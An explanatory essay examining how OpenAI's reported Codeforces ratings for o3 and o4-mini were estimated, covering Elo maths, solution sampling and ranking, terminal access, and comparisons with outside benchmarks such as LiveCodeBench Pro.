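# OpenAI's Codeforces ratings for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025)

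## What did OpenAI report, and what does a rating of 2700 mean?

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported ratings of 2706 for o3 and 2719 for o4-mini on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Both models had terminal access, so they could run commands to compile and test their code before answering. At launch, the newsletter The Pulse listed the two ratings as the highest yet. OpenAI repeated them in a later chart for its gpt-oss models, where it marked both as results with tools and listed the older, smaller o3-mini at 2073 without tools.

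People earn a Codeforces rating by entering contests. OpenAI estimated the ratings of o3 and o4-mini by giving them problems from past contests they had not entered and working out how they would have placed. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, reported on launch day that nobody had yet independently verified any of the company's benchmark results. OpenAI (2025) has since added a notice at the top of its launch announcement that ChatGPT no longer offers either model and that the company has deprecated both for developers.

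### Contests, divisions and problem ratings

Mikhail Mirzayanov launched Codeforces in 2009, and by 2024 it had an estimated 1.7 million users. In a typical contest, everyone has two or three hours to write programs that solve the same handful of short algorithmic or mathematical problems, within set limits on running time and memory. The site runs every program against hidden tests. During the contest, contestants see only their results on a first batch, the pretests. The full set is run afterwards, and a program that passed the pretests can still fail it. Contestants earn more points for quick solutions and lose some for failed submissions. The points determine each contestant's place in the final standings, and the rating calculation uses that place, not the points.

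Contests are split into divisions. Division 1 is for contestants rated about 1900 and above, while Division 2 and the divisions below it have easier problems. Some contests combine the first two. Mirzayanov set the border between Divisions 1 and 2 at 1500 when he introduced ratings, then raised it to 1650. Because the border has changed, a Codeforces rating is best compared with the ratings of contestants from the same period.

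Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as people. In a typical contest, a contestant has roughly a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own, about 75% if the problem is rated 200 points lower, and about 90% if it is 400 points lower. Pinely Round 3, a combined contest from December 2023, is one that OpenAI's researchers used in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). A contestant rated 2700 is almost certain to solve its first problem, rated 800. The same contestant has a 99% chance of solving problem D (1900), about 85% for problem E (2400), 15% for problem G (3000), and 1% for problem H (3500). A 2700 contestant can therefore solve most of a hard contest but usually gets stuck on the last one or two problems.

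### From ratings to probabilities

Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, describes the site's method as a generalisation of Elo, the chess rating system, to contests with many participants. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, the probability that A finishes above B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so 2700 has meaning only relative to other people's ratings. The 400 in the formula was chosen for convenience. As the course notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explain, without any scaling a difference of about 0.48, or nearly one half, gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning. US chess already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, so Arpad Elo made 200 points equal to one half on the unscaled measure, and 400 points equal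 to one.

OpenAI rated o4-mini 13 points above o3. Ten to the power of −13/400 is about 0.93, and 1/1.93 is about 0.52, so if both ratings were exactly right, o4-mini would finish above o3 in about 52% of contests. This small gap makes it less odd that OpenAI's announcement called o3 its most powerful reasoning model and credited it with a new state of the art on Codeforces, although the smaller and cheaper o4-mini had the higher rating.

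With a gap of 600 points, the stronger contestant finishes ahead about 97% of the time, since ten to the power of −1.5 is about 0.03. Both new models were rated slightly more than 600 points above o3-mini. By these ratings, o3-mini would beat either of them in fewer than one contest in thirty, though the new models had tools and o3-mini did not.

(Readers who go to OpenAI's paper will find the formula there without the "1 +" in the denominator. This must be a slip, since in that form two equal contestants would each have a 100% chance of beating the other.)

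For human contestants, the site applies the formula after every contest. It first calculates each person's expected place by adding one to the sum of the probabilities that each other contestant finishes above them. Mirzayanov reports that before a Division 1 round in 2015, the contestant tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while Petr had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 10.7. The site then takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places. For example, someone who was expected to come 16th and comes 4th gets a mean of 8. The site finds the rating at which their expected place would have been 8th and moves their rating halfway towards it. A small correction, worth at most about ten points, keeps ratings across the whole community from gradually rising.

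A person's rating is updated after each contest, so one bad result lowers it. For a model, which has no such record, OpenAI's paper describes a search for the single rating that best fits the model's simulated places in a set of past contests. The result is on the same scale as a person's rating.

### Where 2700 falls

Codeforces gives contestants titles based on their ratings, a system partly modeled on chess. The table shows OpenAI's estimated ratings for its models beside these titles. The three oldest estimates come from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It puts GPT-4o, which was not trained in long reasoning, at 808, and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, at 1258 and 1673.

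| Title | Rating | OpenAI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | below 1200 | GPT-4o, 808 |
| Pupil | 1200–1399 | o1-preview, 1258 |
| Specialist | 1400–1599 | |
| Expert | 1600–1899 | o1, 1673 |
| Candidate master | 1900–2099 | o3-mini, 2073 (no tools) |
| Master | 2100–2299 | |
| International master | 2300–2399 | |
| Grandmaster | 2400–2599 | |
| International grandmaster | 2600–2999 | o3, 2706; o4-mini, 2719 (both with tools) |
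| Legendary grandmaster | 3000 and above | |

The same paper puts GPT-4o at the 11th percentile, o1-preview at the 62nd and o1 at the 89th. It puts an early version of o3, with an estimated rating of 2724, at the 99.8th, which the researchers equate with being among the top 200 active participants in the world. The April ratings are 5 and 18 points lower, so they fall at about the same percentile. If the top 0.2% is about 200 people, that suggests something like 100,000 active participants, far fewer than the 1.7 million users. They are a demanding comparison group, since people who keep entering contests tend to enjoy them and practise.

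o3 rates more than 1000 points above o1 but only about ten percentile points higher, because percentiles level off near the top while ratings keep rising. Some of the improvement presumably came from using more computing power in training. Kahn reports that OpenAI said o3 took about ten times as much to train as o1.

On OpenAI's own numbers, the two models were far stronger than nearly everyone who competes on Codeforces, but far weaker than the handful of people at the very top. In February 2025 the site's ten highest ratings ran from 3431 to 3856. The highest belonged to the Belarusian programmer Gennady Korotkevich, known on the site as tourist, who had reached 4009 the previous August. By the formula, a contestant rated 2706 would finish above the tenth person on that list about once in 66 contests, and above Korotkevich about once in 750.

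An OpenAI system has since closed that gap, at least on AtCoder, a Japanese rival to Codeforces. The Decoder reports that the system beat every human finalist by a wide margin in the algorithm division of AtCoder's 2026 finals. It solved all five problems, including two that were unusually hard even for that event.

### What the announcement leaves open

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with one attempt at each, and pass@k is the share it solves with k attempts at each, where one success is enough. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This chance rises quickly with k for problems the model solves only occasionally.

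In the same Pinely round, for example, the early version of o3 produced 1,162 solutions to a problem rated 2200, and 57 were correct. Its chance of solving the problem was therefore about 5% with one attempt and about 40% with ten. Neither figure is more correct than the other, and human contestants may also resubmit, with a points penalty. But readers need to know k, the number of attempts, to understand what kind of performance a rating summarises.

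The method for choosing which solution to submit matters just as much. OpenAI also rated o1-ioi, a version of o1 it had trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Its estimated rating was 1807. This rose to 2092 when OpenAI discarded every solution that failed the problem's public tests, and to 2214 with the full procedure for choosing among many solutions. Selection therefore added 407 points without further training. By the formula, o1-ioi with the full procedure would beat o1-ioi without it about nine times in ten.

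In April, OpenAI stated that it had evaluated all models at high reasoning effort, comparable to the option that ChatGPT listed as "o4-mini-high". Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers. The 2719 rating therefore does not describe plain o4-mini, which ChatGPT listed separately and which was the version free users could try.

In the text, OpenAI says little about Codeforces beyond claiming a new state of the art. It does not name the contests, state how many attempts each model had, or give a margin of error, either there or in the footnotes. It gives more detail about other tests. For SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software faults, it gives the number of tasks (477) and explains why it left 23 out. For tau-bench, a test of tool use in simulated customer service, it says it averaged five runs to reduce variance. For results with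 web browsing, it describes how it kept the models from looking up the answers.

The missing margin of error matters most for the order of the two models. They are only 13 points apart, and an uncertainty of 50 points would not be surprising for an estimate from a limited number of contests. An error of that size would matter little for their lead of more than 600 points over o3-mini, but the use of tools complicates that comparison. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that o4-mini with a Python interpreter got 99.5% at pass@1 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and warned readers not to compare this with the results of models without tools. The same caution seems right when comparing o4-mini's 2719 with o3-mini's 2073.

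The choice of contests also matters because Codeforces problems and their solutions stay online after a contest ends, so a model may have been trained on them. Only contests held after the model's training data ends avoid this problem. OpenAI's February 2025 paper does name its contests, give their dates and describe the scoring, but its results are for an early version of o3, not the model released in April.

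## How was the December 2024 preview rated, and can the April figures be compared with it?

On 20 December 2024, four months before it released o3, OpenAI announced an earlier version of the model, the o3 preview, on a livestream and gave it an estimated rating of 2727. OpenAI rated the released o3 at 2706, but a 21-point difference is too small to show a decline. The ratings may also come from different ways of choosing which solutions to submit, and that choice can change a rating by far more than 21 points.

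### What OpenAI disclosed in December

Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, presented the figure. According to *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Coconote's machine transcript of the livestream, he said OpenAI achieved it with its "most aggressive" settings for test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. He did not say how many solutions the model generated for each problem or how much time it was allowed.

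Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, copied down the slides as they appeared. One chart plotted Codeforces ratings against estimated cost. o3 was in the top right corner, so it was both the strongest and the most expensive model shown. Another chart rated o3-mini 1697 at low reasoning effort, 1997 at medium and 2073 at high, so thinking longer raised the same model's rating by 376 points.

The same slide rated o1 at 1891, which is 218 points higher than the 1673 that OpenAI published for o1 in February 2025. OpenAI did not explain the difference. Perhaps the December figure came from a later version of o1 or from a more favorable setting.

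OpenAI disclosed very little about the contests. Its employee Nat McAleese, quoted in thezvi's *o3, Oh My*, wrote that the company had tested the model on "recent, unseen programming competitions". Codeforces users who wanted more detail had to go back to OpenAI's earlier post about o1, where the company said only that its simulated contests closely followed the rules and allowed 10 submissions.

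### How OpenAI rated an early o3

In February 2025, OpenAI researchers published a full rating method in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. They used it to rate an early checkpoint of o3, a version saved during the model's development, at 2724. They do not say whether this checkpoint was the o3 preview, but the two ratings are only three points apart and McAleese is among those credited with the paper's evaluation, so the two estimates are probably closely related.

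The researchers used 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, some for Division 1 only and some for combined divisions, with 102 problems in all. All the contests took place after the checkpoint's training data ended. As a second check, the researchers searched that data for text resembling the problems. They left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, which requires a program to exchange messages with the judge and was inconvenient to grade.

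The model could make up to 10 submissions for each problem. The researchers ran each one against the full set of hidden tests and counted the problem as solved if any submission passed them all. Human contestants are at a slight disadvantage because they see only the pretest results during the contest. This probably made little difference, since the pretests in Division 1 contests are usually strong and the checkpoint's first submission passed on 62 of the 73 problems it solved.

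Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a model that works on every problem at once could finish long before any human. The researchers chose not to give the checkpoint full credit for this speed. For each problem it solved, they gave it the median score of the people who solved that problem in the real contest with the same number of failed attempts.

The researchers used these scores to work out where the checkpoint would have placed in each contest. They then used the Elo formula to find the rating that made those placements most likely, averaging so that contests with more entrants did not count more. They also tested the procedure on people and found that it recovered their known ratings.

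The checkpoint solved about 72% of the problems. The very best humans solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

### Choosing ten solutions out of 1,162

The checkpoint generated 1,162 solutions to every problem, and a scoring function learned from data chose which 10 to submit, a method called sample ranking. The scoring function appears only in the paper's appendix, while the main text stresses that o3 needs no hand-written strategy for selecting solutions. That is consistent with using a learned scoring function, but a reader could easily think the model wrote only 10 solutions and submitted them all.

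Problem 1916E, from a contest on 30 December 2023, shows how much ranking can help. The problem is rated 2300, and only 6 of the 1,162 solutions were correct. Ten solutions picked at random would include a correct one only about 5% of the time. The scoring function ranked a correct solution first, which would happen by chance about once in 194 tries, so the checkpoint solved the problem with no failed submissions.

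The ranking was worse on some other problems. On 2002F1, the checkpoint needed nine submissions even though the pool contained 12 correct solutions. On 2002F2, the pool contained seven correct solutions, one more than on 1916E, but none ranked in the top ten.

The paper lists the number of correct solutions for every problem, which allows a rough estimate of how the checkpoint would have done without ranking. The last column of the table gives the rating at which a human contestant would be expected to solve the same number of the 102 problems, based only on the problem ratings.

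| How solutions are submitted | Problems solved | Matching rating |
|---|---|---|
| One, picked at random | about 46 | about 2110 |
| Up to ten, picked at random | about 62 | about 2530 |
| Up to ten, picked by sample ranking | 73 | about 2830 |

This method is cruder than OpenAI's. It ignores speed and penalties, and it puts the ranked result about 100 points above the official 2724, so the gaps between the rows are more informative than the ratings themselves. All three rows use the same model and the same solutions, but ranking adds about 300 points over choosing ten at random, and choosing ten at random adds about 400 points over choosing one.

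### Did speed inflate the rating?

The day after the livestream, Codeforces user raoxj (2024) suggested in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that a model might reach 2727 without being able to solve problems anywhere near that difficulty. People usually solve the hardest problem they can manage late in a contest, when it is worth less than 60% of its full points. If a model instead solves its problems almost immediately, it gets nearly full points for them and can match a stronger human while solving fewer problems.

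To see how large the effect could be, raoxj looked up the score that had earned a performance of about 2727 in each of eight recent contests. raoxj assumed that the model solves problems from easiest to hardest, gets each one right on the first try, and needs less than a minute. To reach that score in the Division 1 contests, the model would have to solve the problems rated 1600 to 1700 every time, but would need only about a 60–80% chance of solving problems rated 2100 to 2400. In Codeforces Round 980, for example, it would need to solve the first two problems and have a 69% chance of solving the third, rated 2400. Assuming one failed submission per problem raised that chance to 79% but did not change which problems the model had to solve. raoxj still called the result extremely impressive, but said it was not the same as being able to solve 2700-rated problems.

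*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later put the effect at 200 to 300 points, stating that some technical reports give models this "free boost" by assuming infinite typing speed. It does not name the reports or show where the range comes from.

Neither criticism holds for the February rating. The researchers agree that speed helps. They write that using the model's real thinking times would have produced a rating above 2724, assuming enough computers to generate all the solutions in parallel, so they used median human scores instead.

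The problems the checkpoint solved also count against raoxj's suggestion. It solved 8 of the 11 problems rated from 2700 to 2900, where a human contestant rated 2724 would be expected to solve about four. Of the 24 rated 3000 or above, it solved three, including one rated 3400. So it did solve problems at and above its own rating, though it had 1,162 solutions to choose from. It was also less consistent than a person would be, failing a problem rated 2000 for which only one of its solutions was correct.

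Using median scores still gives the checkpoint one advantage. A person who spends an hour on one hard problem has an hour less for the others, while the checkpoint gets a typical human score on each problem it solves, even if no single person would have had time for all of them. I don't expect this to be worth close to 200 points, because a median solver is slower on the easy problems than a contestant rated 2700, which lowers the estimate.

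OpenAI never stated how it treated speed when calculating the 2727 rating. If it had assumed instant answers in December and then switched to median scores for the paper, the rating should have dropped by a couple of hundred points, unless the checkpoint had also improved by about that much. The rating dropped by only three points, so the simplest explanation is that OpenAI scored both the same way. There is no similar check on the April ratings.

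### From the preview to the released o3

The o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different model from the preview. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of visual puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model could take images as input, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other product uses, and offered it with less test-time compute than the preview had used.

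These statements are about the version that ARC Prize tested in December, but they should also apply to the Codeforces result. thezvi quotes another OpenAI researcher, Rhythm Garg, who wrote that the company had used one general model for all its o3 evaluations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) shows how much computing power the preview could use. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation tested the preview with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing power. The score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%. The 1,024 samples are close to the 1,162 solutions per problem in the February paper, so sampling on this scale was evidently normal for OpenAI's headline o3 results that winter.

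The comparison depends on whether OpenAI did the same in April, which is unknown. If o3 got its 2706 with one attempt at each problem, it is much stronger than the early checkpoint, which needed a thousand samples and a scoring function to get about the same rating. If OpenAI used the full February procedure again, the two models are about equal. Terminal access is not a clear difference between them, because the early checkpoint also ran code while it worked.

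A chart that OpenAI published with the launch of o3-pro in June 2025 gives some idea of how much the settings affect the released model's rating. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe o3-pro as a version of o3 designed to think longer, built on the same underlying model, and label the chart's results as pass@1. *More Reasoning for Harder Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the Codeforces ratings as 2748 for o3-pro, 2517 for o3 at medium reasoning effort, and 1707 for o1-pro.

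OpenAI's ratings for the same underlying model run from 2517 for o3 at medium effort to 2748 for o3-pro, with April's 2706 in between. This 231-point spread is 11 times the gap between the preview and the April release. By the rating formula, o3-pro would finish above o3 at medium effort in about 79% of contests.

The June ratings may not be directly comparable with the others. o1-pro is a version of o1 that thinks longer, but its June rating of 1707 is well below the 1891 that OpenAI gave o1 in December. A stricter test in June, with one attempt instead of ten, would explain this. If so, o3-pro's lead over the preview is larger than their ratings of 2748 and 2727 show, and the released model, given enough time to think, had overtaken the preview.

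The preview's rating is 21 points higher than the released o3's. If both ratings were exact, the preview would finish above the released o3 in about 53% of contests. But a rating calculated from which of 102 problems a contestant solves has a standard error of roughly 70 points, if each problem is treated as an independent trial. OpenAI could therefore get a 21-point fall by testing one unchanged model on two different sets of contests.

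A strict comparison would require knowing the number of samples, the ranking method and how speed was treated for both ratings. OpenAI has published these details only for the February checkpoint. Outsiders could not settle the question by running the test themselves, because the model OpenAI released was not the December preview.

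## How much did access to a terminal add?

OpenAI seems never to have published a rating for o3 or o4-mini without terminal access, and no outsider seems to have tested either model both ways on the same problems. The closest evidence comes from two other OpenAI models, which gained 159 and 286 points from a terminal at high reasoning effort. If o4-mini gained about as much, its rating without a terminal would have been between about 2430 and 2560. This is a guess, and the true figure could fall outside that range.

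### What a model can do with a terminal

A terminal lets a model compile its program and try the sample inputs from the problem statement before submitting it. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini at high effort made an unusual number of compilation errors without a terminal. They suspect that it had relied on the compiler to catch errors during training, so training did little to teach it to write clean code the first time.

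They also compared 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini, which had no terminal either, with 125 from people of similar rating. o3-mini had 45 more programs that failed the sample tests than the humans did. Running those tests in a terminal would have revealed the failures before submission, but o3-mini would still have had to fix them. Its mistakes were more often in the algorithm than in the code.

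A terminal can also help a model find the algorithm. In the Codeforces problem *Colouring Game*, two players take turns repainting a row of up to 500,000 cells, and the program must work out who wins. The direct calculation is far too slow for long rows. But a model with a terminal can quickly print the results for short rows and notice that, after an irregular start, the values repeat every 34 cells. A program that uses this pattern takes about twenty lines. Without a terminal, the model would have to work out more than a hundred values in its reasoning to find the pattern.

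### How o3 checked its own solution

A model can also use the terminal to test a fast solution against a slow but reliable one. A program that tries every possibility is usually easy to write correctly, but it would exceed the time limit on the large hidden tests. It finishes immediately on tiny inputs, so the model can run both programs on those and compare their outputs.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reproduces a test of this kind that o3 wrote for itself. The problem involves a string and two numbers, m and k. o3 had written a slow program that lists all the answers for a given string and m, and a fast one that finds only the k-th answer on that list. The test works as follows:

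1. For each length from 1 to 4, and each m from 1 up to that length, it makes a random string of a's and b's. That gives ten strings.
2. It runs the slow program on each string to get the full list of answers.
3. It asks the fast program for the first answer, one near the middle and the last, and compares each with the list. That gives 30 comparisons.
4. If any pair differs, it prints the string, the numbers and both answers, then stops. Otherwise it reports that the small random tests passed.

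In the example, the comparisons passed. o3 had also fixed the starting point of the random number generator, so every run would produce the same strings. If a comparison had failed, o3 could have changed the fast program and repeated the same test.

Thirty comparisons on strings of at most four letters can catch many common bugs, such as counting from the wrong position. They cannot show whether the fast program is fast enough, and they would not reveal a misreading of the problem that o3 had built into both programs.

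The researchers report that o3 often does this when a solution is hard to verify, and that it learned to do so through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. For the older o1-ioi, people designed a similar procedure by hand. The model wrote programs that generated 256 random inputs for each part of a problem, and the procedure then grouped the solutions that gave identical outputs.

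The ability to run code was not new in April. The early o3 checkpoint already ran code, and OpenAI had trained o1 to write and run it. But a model does not always make full use of this ability. o1-ioi could compile and run C++ as it worked, yet its rating rose by 285 points when OpenAI discarded the solutions that failed the public tests.

### Terminal access and web search

Some accounts of the April ratings also mention web search. In their introduction, Zheng and colleagues credit both "terminal access and search engines", but when they discuss o4-mini's 2719 rating in detail, they mention only the terminal, tool calls and multiple attempts.

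The difference between a terminal and web browsing matters because old Codeforces problems have published solutions. A model with a search engine could find a finished program, while a model with an offline terminal could only test its own. In its April announcement, OpenAI said that when models could browse during a test, it blocked certain websites and had another model check every attempt for signs of cheating. The only such test it named was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This suggests that the models could not search the web in the Codeforces test, though OpenAI did not say so outright.

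OpenAI did rule out web access at a later contest. In September 2025, its models competed on the problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams. OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky confirmed that the models could compile and test their solutions but had no internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Two OpenAI models tested both ways

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of both models, with and without a terminal, on Codeforces problems that the company had held out of their training. The terminal resembled the one in Codex CLI, a coding agent that OpenAI had launched on the same day as o3 and o4-mini. The models had one attempt at each problem.

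| Model | Reasoning effort | No terminal | Terminal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | low | 1595 | 1653 | +58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 2205 | 2365 | +160 |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 2463 | 2622 | +159 |
| gpt-oss-20b | low | 1366 | 1251 | −115 |
| gpt-oss-20b | medium | 1998 | 2064 | +66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | high | 2230 | 2516 | +286 |

At high effort, the larger model would finish higher with a terminal than without one in about 71% of contests, and the smaller model would do so in about 84%. With a terminal, the smaller model was rated higher than the larger one without a terminal, though the larger has nearly six times as many parameters. Thinking time mattered more than the terminal, as going from low to high effort added 868 points to the larger model's rating without tools.

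OpenAI gives neither the number of problems nor a margin of error. If it used about 102 problems, as in its February paper, each rating has a standard error of roughly 70 points, so the two low-effort differences could be due to chance. The 286-point gain is much less likely to be, especially since both versions of each model presumably faced the same problems, which should cancel out some of the error.

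If the loss at low effort is real, a likely reason is that testing requires reasoning. The model has to write the slow program, read the output and find the fault. At low effort, it may use up its limited reasoning on commands or stop as soon as the samples pass. OpenAI does not offer an explanation.

The same models show the opposite pattern on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, where their tool was a Python interpreter. Python raised the larger model's score from 50.4% to 72.9% at low effort, but only from 92.5% to 97.9% at high effort. The smaller gain is partly because the high-effort score had little room to improve. But AIME answers are also whole numbers below 1000, so a short program can sometimes find one by trying every possibility, with little reasoning from the model. On Codeforces, the program itself is the answer, and one that tries every possibility is usually too slow to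 pass.

### Results from other developers

Models from other companies gained anywhere from almost nothing to several hundred points. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the rating of a small NVIDIA model from 40 Codeforces rounds held between January and July 2025. The estimate rose only 25 points, from 2320 without tools to 2345 with up to 100 calls to a Python interpreter.

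On medium-difficulty problems from a separate set of recent contest problems, the same tool raised the model's success rate from 27.6% to 36.8%. By the rating formula, that improvement on problems of equal difficulty would add about 75 points to its rating. Python may also have helped less than a full terminal would, because it is better suited to trying out an idea than to compiling and timing a finished C++ program.

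*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that coordinates many calls to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a single problem. Its developers tested it on 222 Codeforces problems from 2025, with and without a tool that compiled each program, ran it on samples and on inputs the model made up, and measured its time and memory use. The tool raised the number of problems solved from 213 to 218 and the rating from 3918 to 4263.

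Those 345 points come from five problems. When a system has already solved nearly every problem in a set, each additional one raises its rating a lot, so this gain is not comparable with the gpt-oss gains. The 213 may be more informative, since by 2026 a system could solve 96% of these problems without running any code.

### What this suggests about o4-mini

The gpt-oss models are the best guide because OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3 and tested them at the same high effort. But they are different models, and their gains from the terminal at high effort differ by 127 points even though the two went through much the same training. There is no good reason to expect o4-mini's gain to fall between theirs.

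o4-mini's compilation errors suggest that it depended heavily on its terminal, in which case losing it might cost more than 286 points. Zheng and colleagues put the effect of tools at around 400. Part of such a loss would reflect how OpenAI trained the model, since a model that had always worked without a compiler would probably make fewer of these errors.

However, the terminal may have added less for o4-mini than for the gpt-oss models, which had one attempt per problem. If OpenAI allowed o4-mini ten submissions per problem, as it did the early o3 checkpoint, then even without a terminal o4-mini would have solved some problems after first submitting a program with a mistake that a terminal would have caught.

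OpenAI warned against comparing AIME scores achieved with and without tools, saying that "access to a computer meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of the exam. With Python, o3 scored 98.4% on it, nearly as much as o4-mini. OpenAI gave no such warning for Codeforces.

In OpenAI's later chart, o4-mini with tools leads o3-mini without tools by 646 points. If terminal access added between 159 and 286 points, o4-mini still leads by roughly 360 to 490, which is a large improvement. Even if it added 400, o4-mini would lead by 246.

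### Is it fair to compare a model with a terminal to people?

Human contestants use their own computers to compile their programs, run them on the sample tests, and check fast solutions against slow ones. A terminal lets a model do the same, so it does not make the comparison with humans unfair, and if anything, a model without one is at a disadvantage.

In its olympiad programming benchmark, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, gives the model what the contest gives a contestant, including the sample inputs and the scripts to compile and run programs, but no internet access. The model is worse off than a human contestant in one respect, because it receives no score until it has finished.

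On 14 September 2024, Codeforces banned AI tools during contests, but it cannot check whether contestants comply, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). All the contests in OpenAI's February paper took place before the ban, so some contestants may have had help from a model. That help probably made little difference to the strongest contestants, since OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model at the time, at only 808.

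Zheng and colleagues argue that benchmarks should report a model's own reasoning separately from what it does with tools. That makes sense for measuring unaided reasoning, but a Codeforces rating predicts how a contestant will place against others who all have a compiler.

Time is a more serious source of unfairness. A person who spends ten minutes writing a slow solution to check a fast one finishes later and earns fewer points, but the early o3 checkpoint lost no points for testing under OpenAI's February method.

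## Did outside tests confirm the ratings?

Outside tests did not directly confirm the ratings. Neither of the two most detailed outside studies repeated OpenAI's conditions, and neither tested o3. One of them, the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, rated o4-mini at 2116, 603 points below OpenAI's 2719. Differences between the two tests could account for most of that gap, but OpenAI has published too little for anyone to calculate exactly how much each difference contributed.

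### What LiveCodeBench Pro measured

Zheng and colleagues, who included programming olympiad medallists, released the benchmark in June 2025. It had 584 problems from contests held up to 25 April 2025, mostly Codeforces rounds, ICPC contests and olympiads. The group collected each problem as it appeared in a contest, before anyone had posted a solution. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard.

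Each model received the problem statement with its time and memory limits, and had to reply with a C++ program without using a terminal or web search. With one attempt per problem, o4-mini at high reasoning effort solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its rating of 2116 was the highest of any model tested, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1992, and put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

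These percentages probably do not cover all 584 problems. Every model's easy and medium scores match a whole number of problems out of 71 (o4-mini's are 59/71 and 38/71), so each column seems to come from 71 problems.

Zheng and colleagues calculated the model's rating with the Elo formula, using each problem's rating in place of an opponent's. They searched for the rating that best fits the model's successes and failures. The method also pulls the result towards a starting guess, whose value they do not give. Without that pull, the best rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the number the model solved. So for a given set of problems, the rating depends only on how many the model solved, not on which ones or how quickly. A compilation error on a beginner's problem lowers the rating as much as a failure on one rated 2500, which hurts a model that made as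 many compilation errors as o4-mini did.

The rating of 2116 looks low given o4-mini's pass rates. A person with that rating would solve only about a fifth of the medium-tier problems if their ratings were spread evenly from 2000 to 3000, but o4-mini solved more than half. Even counting its failures on easy problems, solving 97 of 142 problems would fit a rating nearer 2300. Perhaps the starting guess pulled the rating down, or the group calculated it from different problems.

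The score of zero on hard problems is weak evidence against OpenAI's figure of 2719 unless the hard tier had many problems. Someone with that rating would solve about 10% of problems rated 3100 and about 3% of those rated 3300.

o4-mini's ability also varied a lot by topic. On problems that need a segment tree, a standard data structure for answering queries about ranges, its rating was 2495. On interactive problems it was only around 1500. OpenAI left a contest with an interactive problem out of its February test of the early o3 checkpoint. If it did the same in April, it spared the models one of their weakest areas, though only about 4% of the benchmark's problems are interactive.

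### Where could the other 603 points come from?

Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating at medium effort rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. That was still 385 points below OpenAI's rating of 2719, and they conjecture that tools and terminal access account for most of the remaining gap.

The calculation is flawed because it uses medium-effort results, while OpenAI ran its models at high effort. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one attempt, high effort raised o4-mini's rating by 323 points. If ten attempts had added the same 541 points as at medium effort, o4-mini would have reached 2657 without any tools, 62 points short of OpenAI's figure. The real gain would probably have been smaller, since a stronger model leaves fewer problems for extra attempts to solve. Zheng and colleagues could not check this because they stopped at three attempts for the high setting,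 where some reasoning ran to 100,000 tokens and each pass cost about $200.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI allowed more than one attempt per problem. Zheng and colleagues describe the 2719 as pass@k and cite OpenAI's launch announcement, but its text gives no number of attempts for Codeforces. In August 2025 OpenAI charted the same rating beside its gpt-oss results, which used one attempt per problem. This is a hint that the April rating did too, but OpenAI may have copied the older number into the new chart. If o4-mini got 2719 with one attempt, the terminal, the contests and the rating method have to explain the whole gap.

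Older OpenAI models offer a way to separate the terminal from the rest, because LiveCodeBench Pro rated two of them as well.

| Model | OpenAI's rating | LiveCodeBench Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2719 (with tools) | 2116 | 603 |
| o3-mini | 2073 (no tools) | 1777 | 296 |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 592 | 216 |

o3-mini had no tools in either test, and OpenAI's rating is still 296 points higher. So something other than tools, whether the contests, the method or the number of attempts, produces a gap of two or three hundred points. o4-mini's gap is larger than the other two by 307 and 387 points, and the terminal is the obvious candidate for that excess. This lands close to the group's own estimate by a sounder route, and somewhat above the gains that OpenAI measured for gpt-oss. It assumes that OpenAI gave all three models the same number of attempts, which nobody outside the company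 can check.

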